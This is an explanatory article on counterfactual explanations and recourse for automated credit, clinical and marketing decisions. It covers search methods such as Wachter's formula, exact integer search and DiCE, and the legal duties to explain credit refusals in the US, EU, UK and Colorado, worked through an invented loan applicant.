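# Counterfactual explanations in credit, clinical and marketing decisions: what people are owed, and when the suggested changes cannot be made

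## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is recourse?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a person for an automated decision about them to go the other way. A bank that refuses a loan might write to the applicant, "With an income of $40,000, you would have qualified." Lenders, makers of clinical software and marketing companies can generate such statements by computer, without anyone looking into the individual case. Recourse is a set of actions by which the person can in fact obtain the favourable decision, so an applicant can have a true counterfactual explanation and still have no recourse.

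Both ideas apply to decisions that an organisation makes with a model, which is a formula or program that takes in information about a person, such as income or blood pressure, and produces a number. Each item of information is called a feature, and the number is the person's score. The threshold is the value the score must reach for a favourable decision or, on scales such as risk of illness, stay below. In machine learning, a computer uses records of past customers or patients to work out how much each feature should count. The resulting model may combine so many features that no person could follow it by reading it.

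The organisation chooses the threshold. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a lender that accepts someone with a fairly high chance of default because the interest rate is high enough to make up for the risk. A shop choosing whom to send a promotion may multiply the chance that each customer buys by the likely size of the purchase, which may rank customers quite differently from the chance of buying alone. A refusal is therefore not the same as a forecast that the applicant will default, so explaining the forecast may not explain the refusal.

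### Ana's application

Ana is an invented applicant. To score her, the lender takes her income in thousands of dollars, adds 10 for each year in her current job, and subtracts 0.5 for each percentage point of her credit card limit that she is using. It approves scores of 10 or more. Ana earns $30,000, has spent one year in her job and uses 80% of her limit, so she scores 0.

| | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Card limit in use | Score |
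|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 30 | 1 | 80% | 30 + 10 − 40 = 0 |
| Higher income | 40 | 1 | 80% | 40 + 10 − 40 = 10 |
| Longer in the job | 30 | 2 | 80% | 30 + 20 − 40 = 10 |
| Lower card use | 30 | 1 | 60% | 30 + 10 − 30 = 10 |

Each of the three changes is enough by itself, so each gives a true counterfactual explanation of Ana's refusal. Combinations work too. For example, an income of $35,000 with card use of 70% also comes to 10. Since there are several possible explanations, a person or program has to choose among them.

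An older style of explanation lists how much each feature contributed to the score. Ana would learn that her card use lowered her score by 40 points, but not what change would have been enough for approval. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose features with the largest weights are income and loan amount. The weights alone don't show whether the applicant would get the loan by changing one of them or both, or whether changing both would still not be enough.

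### Where the idea came from, and why lenders liked it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made counterfactual explanations popular with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues suggested a way to avoid that dispute. An organisation could state which feature values led to a person's score, and which other values would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. Ideally, the statement describes the smallest change that would alter the outcome, which they based on the philosophical idea of the "closest possible world".

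Such a statement describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with someone who trusts people because they are Capricorns. If a lender did the same, "you would have got the loan had you been born in early January" would be a correct counterfactual explanation, even though the lender's policy would be absurd.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues trace the approach to 2014 work by Martens and Provost on programs that sort documents, where the explanation was the part of the input whose absence would have changed the result. The 2017 paper tied the idea to loans and the law and attracted attention from businesses.

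Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list the attractions of counterfactual explanations for lenders. A lender can use as complicated a model as it likes and keep it secret, which protects trade secrets and makes the model harder to game. It can also automatically give the applicant a concrete explanation, and apparently satisfy legal requirements in both the United States and Europe.

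The lender's rule stays secret only if the lender gives few explanations. If Ana receives all three of her single changes, she can see that $10,000 of income, one year in the job and 20 points of card use are worth the same to the lender. If she then guesses that the lender adds these factors up, she has the whole rule and can predict its decision on anybody. Explanations reveal real models far more slowly, but Barocas and colleagues see the same tension there, because giving an applicant more counterfactuals helps her more but also brings the lender closer to disclosing its model.

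### From a counterfactual to recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. They wanted lenders to give refused applicants a list of changes, any one of which would reverse the decision, such as going from five credit cards to three or cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000. Their program leaves out changes to immutable features, such as age. It also allows some features to change in only one direction, so it can suggest earning a doctorate but not losing one.

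A suggestion is valid if the model gives the other decision for the suggested values. All three of the suggestions from Ana's lender are valid. The cost of a change is the money, time and effort the person must spend to make it, which a formula can only approximate.

A valid list of changeable features still isn't recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that people learn "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". An action that changes one feature can also change others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who raises his income by changing employers and thereby resets his length of employment. Ana could do the same. She reads that $40,000 would have been enough, finds a job that pays it, and reapplies with no years in her current job. Her score is 40 + 0 − 40, which is 0 again.

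The lender can also make the opposite error and ask for too much. Karimi and colleagues imagine an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. Her lender adds the salary to five times the balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. If she changes only her salary or only her balance, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, which is enough because 85,000 plus five times 28,000 is 225,000. The $25,000 raise in the counterfactual explanation was two and a half times as large as the one she needed.

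Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, split the applicant's question into what profile would have led to the loan and what actions would have led to that profile. A lender can answer the first part by querying its own model, but to answer the second it must know how a person's circumstances affect one another, which is much harder.

### Three things a person may want

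Wachter and colleagues named three purposes for an explanation: to help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They thought counterfactuals could help with all three. That may be true of counterfactuals in general, but a one-sentence counterfactual seldom serves all three purposes.

Suppose the lender tells Ana only that a second year in her job would have been enough. This is good advice, since all she has to do is wait, but it explains the refusal poorly because it leaves out her card use, which took more points off her score than her whole income added. Barocas and colleagues worry about a more serious case, in which the easiest feature to change had little to do with the refusal. An applicant who hears only about that feature may believe the outcome was within her control when the model had relied largely on something like race. US credit law instead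 requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the main factors they counted against the applicant, whether or not she can change them.

Suppose the lender's file wrongly shows Ana using 80% of her card limit when she uses 55%. Her true score is 12.5, so she should have the loan. If the lender tells her that card use of 60% would have been enough, she spots the mistake because she is already below that. If it mentions only income or years in the job, she never finds out, and may spend a year making up for a clerical error. Huang and Grote (2026) describe a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, in which a mortgage applicant's recorded ratio of debt to income is wrong, and conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to catch errors. It is better to show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

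Wachter and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite, that when an organisation holds tens of thousands of items on someone, a counterfactual at least points to the ones worth checking. Huang and Grote are clearly right about a file like Ana's, which has three entries. But checking everything in a very long file is also a heavy burden, and a counterfactual that sometimes points to the error is better than no guidance.

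The difference between contesting a decision and seeking recourse is greater in cases of discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it had he been white. A program looking for the smallest change would report the extra year, but Kenji needs the fact about race to demand that the employer revoke the decision. From cases like this, they argue that no single counterfactual can serve both for contesting a decision and for recourse, because the features an organisation must not use tend to be those a person can't change. Their own mortgage example suggests that this is a little too strong, since the debt ratio that exposes a wrong record is also something a borrower can work on. But it holds for discrimination, where the person and the organisation are adversaries. An employer that can choose which true explanation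 to give has a strong incentive to tell Kenji about the experience.

### Borrowers, patients and people who see advertisements

Ana wants the decision changed. The lender will lend to her once her score reaches 10, whether or not she has become a safer borrower, so only the score matters for her purposes.

A patient wants to improve the illness itself, and a risk score only estimates it. Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a model of diabetes risk, stating for example the insulin reading at which a person's risk score would have been about 0.5. A patient can't directly set her insulin reading, and lowering it might do nothing for the disease. They accepted that doctors may need a causal model to choose a treatment. Following a clinical counterfactual could even do harm. Huang and Grote describe a hypothetical patient, Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk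 of chronic fatigue. He learns that he would not have been rated high risk if he ate meat. The pattern behind the rating is real, since vegan diets often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so eating meat would improve his score and could make him sicker.

People targeted by an advertisement may want to be left alone. Social media platforms infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from the pages people have "liked", and advertisers use these inferences to choose an audience. *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016) looks for the smallest set of Likes whose removal would have prevented the inference, and proposes a "cloaking device" that lets users hide them from the algorithm. Users need to hide only a small portion of their Likes to block an inference.

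This is still a counterfactual explanation, but the user changes nothing about herself. The platform just stops using some of its data about her. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) explains why the platform's cooperation matters. When the data come from ordinary use of a service, people doing their own cloaking would have to restrict their behaviour, down to the songs they play on Spotify. Some people want a promotion that a company sends to others, and their position is more like Ana's.

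### Implausible and unattainable suggestions

Suggestions can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is that a suggestion can be implausible, meaning that hardly any real person has that combination of feature values. For example, Ana's lender would approve someone with five years in the current job, card use of 80% and an income of zero, because 0 + 50 − 40 = 10, but hardly anyone stays five years in a job that pays nothing.

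An unattainable suggestion describes a change that some people can make but this person can't. Suppose a lender suggests that Ana raise her income to $40,000. Plenty of people earn that much, but her employer pays everyone in her grade $30,000, and she looks after her mother in the evenings, so she can't take on more hours or move to another town.

In their survey, Karimi and colleagues distinguish a realistic profile from one the person can achieve, using the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East whom the United States refuses a visa to attend a conference. Students with the same record and a different birthplace do get visas, so the suggested profile is realistic, but he can't change where he was born. Birthplace is the extreme case, an immutable feature, which nobody can change. Conversely, a person may take only steps that are open to her and end up with a combination of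 values so rare that the model's score is based on few similar cases.

The two faults need different remedies. A lender can screen out implausible suggestions by checking its files for similar past applicants. It can't identify unattainable ones that way, because a change that is easy for most customers may be impossible for a particular applicant. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) therefore has people mark the features they cannot change before the program looks for a suggestion. The lender's three features include nothing about Ana's mother, so the lender would have to ask.

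## What must a lender tell a refused applicant by law?

An American lender must give a refused applicant its main reasons, but it need not suggest any changes. In the European Union, Ana can demand an explanation of how her data led to the result, and the EU's highest court has accepted a kind of counterfactual as one way to give it. Neither American nor European law requires her lender to ask about her mother before suggesting a higher income.

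### Principal reasons in the United States

Two federal statutes apply to a refusal like Ana's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating, for example by race or sex, and requires them to explain refusals. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the use of credit reports, the files that companies such as Equifax keep on people's borrowing.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender has 30 days to notify Ana of its decision once her application is complete. If it refuses her, it must either give its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation's text, which BankersOnline reproduces, a lender can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 0 and we require 10" would not be enough, even though Ana would learn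 how far she fell short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, also publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and four has become the usual limit. The lender must give the reasons it actually used and may not leave out any principal reason. It need not explain how or why a feature counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a real reason even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example of a car's age.

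To identify the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each feature with an average. Under the commentary, this may be the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the threshold. The principal reasons are the features on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The lender may also use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

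With invented averages for Ana's lender, the calculation looks like this:

| Points for | Income | Years in job | Card limit in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Average of barely approved applicants | 34 | 12 | −35 | 11 |
| Ana's shortfall against them | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Average of all applicants | 52 | 28 | −25 | 55 |
| Ana's shortfall against them | 22 | 18 | 15 | 55 |

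Suppose the lender gives two reasons. If it compares Ana with barely approved applicants, it will list her card use and then her income. If it compares her with all applicants, it will list her income and then her years in the job, but not her card use. The commentary describes both methods.

Neither calculation uses the 10 points that Ana was missing, so the averages would be poor targets for her. Barely approved applicants use 70% of their card limits on average, but if Ana got down to 70%, she would score 5 and the lender would refuse her again. All applicants earn $52,000 on average, but Ana would have qualified with $40,000. The lender doesn't have to send her the averages and can send just the words "income" and "length of employment".

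The American rule protects her from a lender that mentions only the second year in her job, because card use is her first principal reason when she is compared with barely approved applicants. A lender therefore can't safely replace the statement of reasons with a counterfactual explanation, although it can add one.

The comparison with averages works for a scorecard like the one Ana's lender uses, where each feature earns its own points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of income depends on the other features, so income has no fixed number of points. The lender first has to estimate how much each feature contributed, and two reasonable methods may produce different principal reasons.

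Many refusals also involve a loan officer. If an application passes the scoring stage and the officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score alone doesn't decide the application and the officer turns it down, the reasons must come from both stages. When a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a separate duty when a lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key features that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person. These features explain the score, but the lender may have refused for other reasons. Under the commentary, listing these features doesn't satisfy the duty to give principal reasons. The Federal Reserve Board revised the model notices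 so that lenders can meet both duties in one letter, which may therefore contain two lists that don't match.

### What changed in Washington

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In the first, it warned lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complicated to explain. Under the second, lenders could not pick a reason from the checklist in the Bureau's sample forms unless it was the actual one, according to *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), a summary from ICBA, a trade association of community banks.

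The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Its *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons under the statute and Regulation B, which state attorneys general and banking regulators can also enforce. Lenders no longer have the CFPB's public interpretation of the rule, and they may reasonably expect less pressure from the CFPB.

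Lenders must still send the same notice, but a later change limits what applicants can do with the reasons in it. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, and *CFPB Rule Summaries*, kept by NASCUS, an association of state credit union regulators, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. Under the effects test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that excluded far more people of one race, even if nobody intended it. An applicant who read "length of residence" in her notice might have used it to start building such a claim. Under the current regulation, she would have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her race.

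### A refused phone contract in Austria

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman known in the proceedings as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had assessed her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy. The judgment recounts her attempts to find out why.

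Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight in her score. The score and other information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

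D&B gave her nothing further after losing. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each feature, such as date of birth, address and sex, along with the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each feature, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also called for a list of scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

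The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. The Court answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory. It held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would qualify, so much of the expert's list would have been unsuitable to send CK. A company also can't refuse on the grounds that its model is too complex to explain. D&B also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the flattering one it had shown her.

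In one paragraph of the judgment, on counterfactuals, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation telling CK how far "a variation in the personal data" D&B used would have changed her result. The press release on the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the point.

The Court permitted counterfactuals as one option among others. It did not require the smallest variation, or one that the person could bring about. CK's data, for example, included her date of birth. "You would have got the contract had you been ten years older" describes a variation in that data and its effect on the result, so it fits the Court's wording, even though it would be useless to her as advice.

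The Court, however, saw the explanation mainly as a way to let people exercise their rights to state their view and contest the decision, not as advice. The sentence about CK's age could be very useful for that, since she might have grounds to complain of discrimination. But the Court did not specify which variation the company should describe, so a credit agency could report some harmless feature instead, as Huang and Grote feared Kenji's employer would. CK's best protection is the broader duty to explain the principles actually applied, which a judge could rely on to reject a single, conveniently chosen counterfactual.

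D&B's argument about trade secrets partly succeeded. A lender in the EU that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much Ana may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a blanket exclusion.

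### Who owes the explanation in Europe

The phone operator refused CK, but D&B calculated the score. In an earlier German case, a lender likewise refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If the Court had agreed, the woman would have had no way to find out how her score was calculated, since lenders generally don't know.

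In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then give the person the explanation. CK's case had been on hold for this ruling, which left open what the explanation must contain.

The GDPR's special rules cover only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a lender whose staff seriously weigh the score along with other evidence may fall outside them. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers have the right to get from the lender a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, to give the lender their own view, and to ask it to review the assessment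 and the decision. These rights depend on each country's national legislation, and the directive doesn't cover mortgages.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems another right to an explanation. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the article could be relevant to a claim like Ana's, but it applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For an ordinary consumer loan, it seems to add little to the GDPR and Article 18(8). It is more likely to matter when a loan officer refuses a mortgage partly because of a score, since neither of the other two rights clearly covers that case.

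The EU AI Act, as adopted, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so it's debatable whether postponing them would also postpone Article 86.

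The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions when it left the EU. Its courts may consider the ruling in CK's case but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on decisions made solely by computer, but it requires companies to tell people about significant decisions of this kind and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under older consumer credit law, a British lender that refuses someone because of a credit reference agency's information must say so and identify the agency. No British statute entitles the applicant to a counterfactual.

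### Colorado from January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law on AI that never took effect. Besides lending, it covers areas such as employment, housing and insurance, but not advertising or most health-care providers. The act applies to a company if an automated system's output, such as a score, is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome.

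Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's part in it. It must also explain the person's rights and provide a simple way to find out the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. The statute doesn't expressly require the company to give its reasons, but the attorney general's proposed rules of August 2026 would. Under the draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a company must state its principal reasons specifically. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal standards would not. A company that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach.

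Refused borrowers will see less of this, because lenders already send federal notices. Under the act, a federal notice is enough if it also meets the state's disclosure requirements. The draft rules make this easier by letting the federal reasons serve as the state's reasons, provided the lender adds the explanation of rights and the way to request more information, and sends the notice within 30 days of the decision. When no federal notice is due, the lender must give the explanation Colorado requires. In one of the draft's examples, a bank must do this after using an automated system to send a customer's overdue card debt to collections.

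The substitution applies only to notices. Borrowers keep the act's two other rights, to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision. If the lender refuses Ana the loan because of a clerical error about her card use, she can have the figure corrected and ask for a new decision. She cannot demand that the score itself be corrected, since the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores.

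The company must offer the human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute doesn't define. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence available, and not simply defer to the system. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main features behind the output.

Businesses objected to the detail of the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits the statute's duties to consider evidence and not to defer to the system. His complaint about scores is stronger. The revised draft of October 2026 would let people request the scores that a system gave them, and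 Crenshaw fears that they could use these to work out the model. They could do so for a rule as simple as the one Ana's lender uses. He also wants the state to exempt tools that only apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility cut-offs. That exemption might put some simple scorecards outside the act.

The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the office must adopt final rules before the act takes effect. Ana couldn't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies will generally get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement.

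California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that Californians will be able to ask how a system processed their information and what output it gave. With some exceptions, businesses must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer. These rules cover only decisions made without real human involvement, whereas Colorado's also cover systems that assist a human decision-maker. California's rules may matter little for loans, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

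### What each law gives a refused borrower

| | Explanation | Counterfactual | Correction of data | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Principal reasons, usually no more than four | Not required | Borrower can dispute errors in credit reports | Not required |
| European Union | Procedure and principles actually applied | One acceptable way to explain | Yes | Yes, after a solely automated decision or an automated assessment for consumer credit |
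| United Kingdom | Meaningful information about the logic | Not required | Yes | Yes, after a solely automated decision |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Federal reasons, plus the system's role and data | Not required | Yes, but not of scores or predictions | Yes, if commercially reasonable |

None of these laws requires a suggested change to be attainable, or settles whether the lender must honour the suggestion later. The reason for refusal is often something the applicant cannot change. American law allows some scoring systems to use age, and a lender that refuses someone largely because of age under such a system must list age as a reason. One sample disclosure in Colorado's August draft gives a three-year-old felony conviction as the ground for automatic refusal.

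A reason based on a fixed cut-off can also work as a counterfactual, even if it wasn't intended as one. In another of Colorado's examples, a programme that helps people with house-buying costs refuses an applicant because her income is above its $75,000 limit. She can see what income would have qualified, but she is unlikely to want to earn less in order to qualify.

The rules come closest to practical advice when the problem is missing paperwork. Under Regulation B, a lender may respond to an incomplete application with a notice of what is missing instead of a refusal. Colorado's draft requires a company that refused someone for lack of information to list what it would need, such as five years of employment history. But the company need not accept the documents until the person asks for human review.

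Ana could also bring up her mother during human review, in the EU by using her right to express her point of view and in Colorado by telling the reviewer. The reviewer could take this into account but would have no duty to find her another way to qualify.

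## How is a counterfactual computed?

European law accepts a counterfactual as an explanation but does not specify which one the lender should send. In practice, a search program chooses it, using settings the applicant never sees. The program runs changed versions of the applicant's data through the lender's model and looks for the smallest change that reaches the threshold.

### The search formula

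Wachter and colleagues wrote this search as a formula. The program looks for the feature values x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

For Ana, x stands for her present values and x′ for the changed ones. The model's score for the changed values is f(x′), and y′ is the score she needs, 10. The squared part is a penalty for missing that score. Ana now misses it by 10 points, so her penalty is 100, and it is zero for any x′ that scores exactly 10. The other part, d, is the distance between the changed values and her present ones. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much missing the score matters relative to making a large change.

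The program starts with a low λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target. Suppose only Ana's years in the job can vary, and each extra year adds 0.5 to the distance. With λ at 0.001, the sum is smallest when she changes nothing. At 0.01 the best answer is nine more months, which gives a score of 7.5, and at 0.1 it is just under a year, with a score of 9.75. The score gets closer to 10 as λ rises but never reaches it. Ana would still be refused at 9.75, so the lender has to round the answer up and check it before writing to her.

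With a complicated model, the program can't solve the sum directly. It starts from random values and moves in small steps that each make the sum smaller, much as a computer trains a neural network. To choose each step, it must be able to calculate how the score responds to a slight change in each feature. The search can get stuck where every small step makes the sum larger, even though a better answer exists further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore search from several starting points and keep the best result, which is usually good but may not be the smallest possible change.

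### What counts as a small change?

Income runs to tens of thousands of dollars and years in a job rarely pass 40, so adding up raw differences would make no sense. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far people typically are from the middle value. If five customers earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $100,000, the middle income is $50,000. The gaps between their incomes and the middle are $20,000, $10,000, $0, $10,000 and $50,000, and the MAD is the middle gap by size, $10,000. The one high earner hardly affects it. The distance is the sum of all the changes after this division.

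Adding up the changes also tends to produce short explanations, because spreading a change over several features doesn't help when one feature raises the score more for the same distance. Squaring the changes before adding them would favour many small changes.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They took one student, with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and used three distances to find what would have given him an average prediction. With plain squared differences, he needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted for the spread of each feature, he needed 2.9 and 34.1. With the MAD distance, only his exam score had to change, to 34.9.

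The program treated race as a number and returned values such as −0.4. The fix was to run the search once for each real value and keep the closer answer. For the two black students in the examples, the result changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A result that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction was independent of race, as Kenji's case showed.

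### Two lenders, one score, two letters

Suppose two lenders both use the scoring rule that refused Ana but have different customers. At the first lender, the MADs are 10 for income (in thousands), 2 for years in the job and 20 for card use. At the second, they are 20, 1 and 20.

| Change that would get Ana approved | Distance at the first lender | Distance at the second lender |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |
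| One more year in the job | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Card use down by 20 points | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 |

The first lender writes that she needs one more year in the job, and the second that she needs $10,000 more income. Both lenders would approve her after either change. Their explanations differ only because the second lender's customers vary more in income and less in how long they have held their jobs.

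Barocas and colleagues illustrated this objection with two lenders, one that treats a year on the job as equal to $5,000 of income and another that treats it as equal to $10,000. These scales come from the lenders' data, not from the life of the person who has to make the change. Ana can follow the first lender's letter by waiting, but the second asks for more income, which is useless to her because her pay is fixed. Wachter and colleagues called the MAD distance only a "sensible first choice", to be refined for the subject and the task, but most later work on counterfactuals adopted it.

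Barocas and colleagues would rather measure how much of a burden the change would be for the person. That is plainly the right quantity, but it varies from one applicant to the next, and people may struggle to describe all their constraints. A lender that uses the MAD distance is still making a judgment about burden, because it assumes that whatever varies a lot among its customers is easy for Ana to change.

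### Exact search over permitted actions

Ustun and colleagues start from a list of what the person may do. Their method works for linear scores, in which each feature adds or subtracts points independently, as at Ana's lender. It needs to know the points for every feature, and it goes like this:

1. For each feature the person can change, the lender lists the permitted new values. Ana's list might be an income of $35,000 or $40,000, two years in the job, and card use of 70% or 60%.
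2. The program gives each entry a cost.
3. It looks for the cheapest selection, with at most one new value per feature, that gains at least the missing points. Ana is missing 10.
4. It records the answer, rules out that combination of features, and searches again for the next suggestion.

When the program minimizes distance as the first lender measures it, it finds the second year in the job first, then the other ways of gaining 10 points. Ana's list allows only 18 combinations, including the one where nothing changes, so she could check them by hand. For longer lists, Ustun and colleagues use integer programming, a standard technique that finds the best combination without trying them all. In their credit examples, it took less than a tenth of a second per person.

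In one example, a model trained on 30,000 credit card customers refused a customer whose most recent payment was zero. The customer could have reversed the decision with a payment of $790, or with a payment of $515 and one more month with a zero balance.

Their costs use percentiles, meaning a person's position in the population. For suggestions to applicants, the cost of a change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of people above the old value to the share above the new one. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs ln(0.50/0.45), about 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th costs ln(0.10/0.05), about 0.69. This reflects the idea that it is harder to climb near the top. But a percentile of income counts the same as a percentile of any other feature unless an expert adjusts it, so the objection of Barocas and colleagues applies here too.

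The main advantage of exact search is that it can prove that an applicant has no recourse under a given list of permitted actions. If it finds nothing, no action on the list would work, whereas a step-by-step search can miss one that would. The proof is only as reliable as the list, though, and it doesn't carry over to models in which the features interact.

### A set of suggestions to choose from

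If the lender can't know which change suits Ana, it can send several and let her pick. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), Mothilal, Sharma and Tan extend the formula of Wachter and colleagues to a whole set of counterfactuals, in a program called DiCE. It makes the following sum as small as possible:

average penalty for missing the decision + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × variety

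To measure variety, the program calculates 1 ÷ (1 + distance) for each pair of suggestions. The result is 1 for identical suggestions and smaller the further apart they are. For a set of two, variety is 1 minus the square of that number. At the first lender, suggested incomes of $40,000 and $41,000 are 0.1 apart, so their variety is about 0.17. Suggesting an income of $40,000 and, as the alternative, a second year in the job gives a distance of 1.5 and a variety of 0.84. For larger sets, the program puts the results for all pairs into a table and takes its determinant, which is zero if any two suggestions are identical.

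DiCE also changes the penalty. The squared version rises when a score is too high as well as when it is too low, and if the target is a 100% chance of repayment, it pushes towards needlessly large changes. Mothilal and colleagues use a penalty that drops to zero once the score is safely past the threshold. After finding a counterfactual, the program undoes small changes one at a time, as long as the new decision still holds, so that fewer features change. Users can set limits, such as a maximum income, or name the features that may vary.

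Like the original formula, this version of DiCE works only if the program can calculate how the model responds to small changes. On four data sets, including loans from the online lender LendingClub, nearly all its suggestions were valid, even when it gave ten at a time. But more varied suggestions lie further from the person's present situation.

### How researchers grade the results

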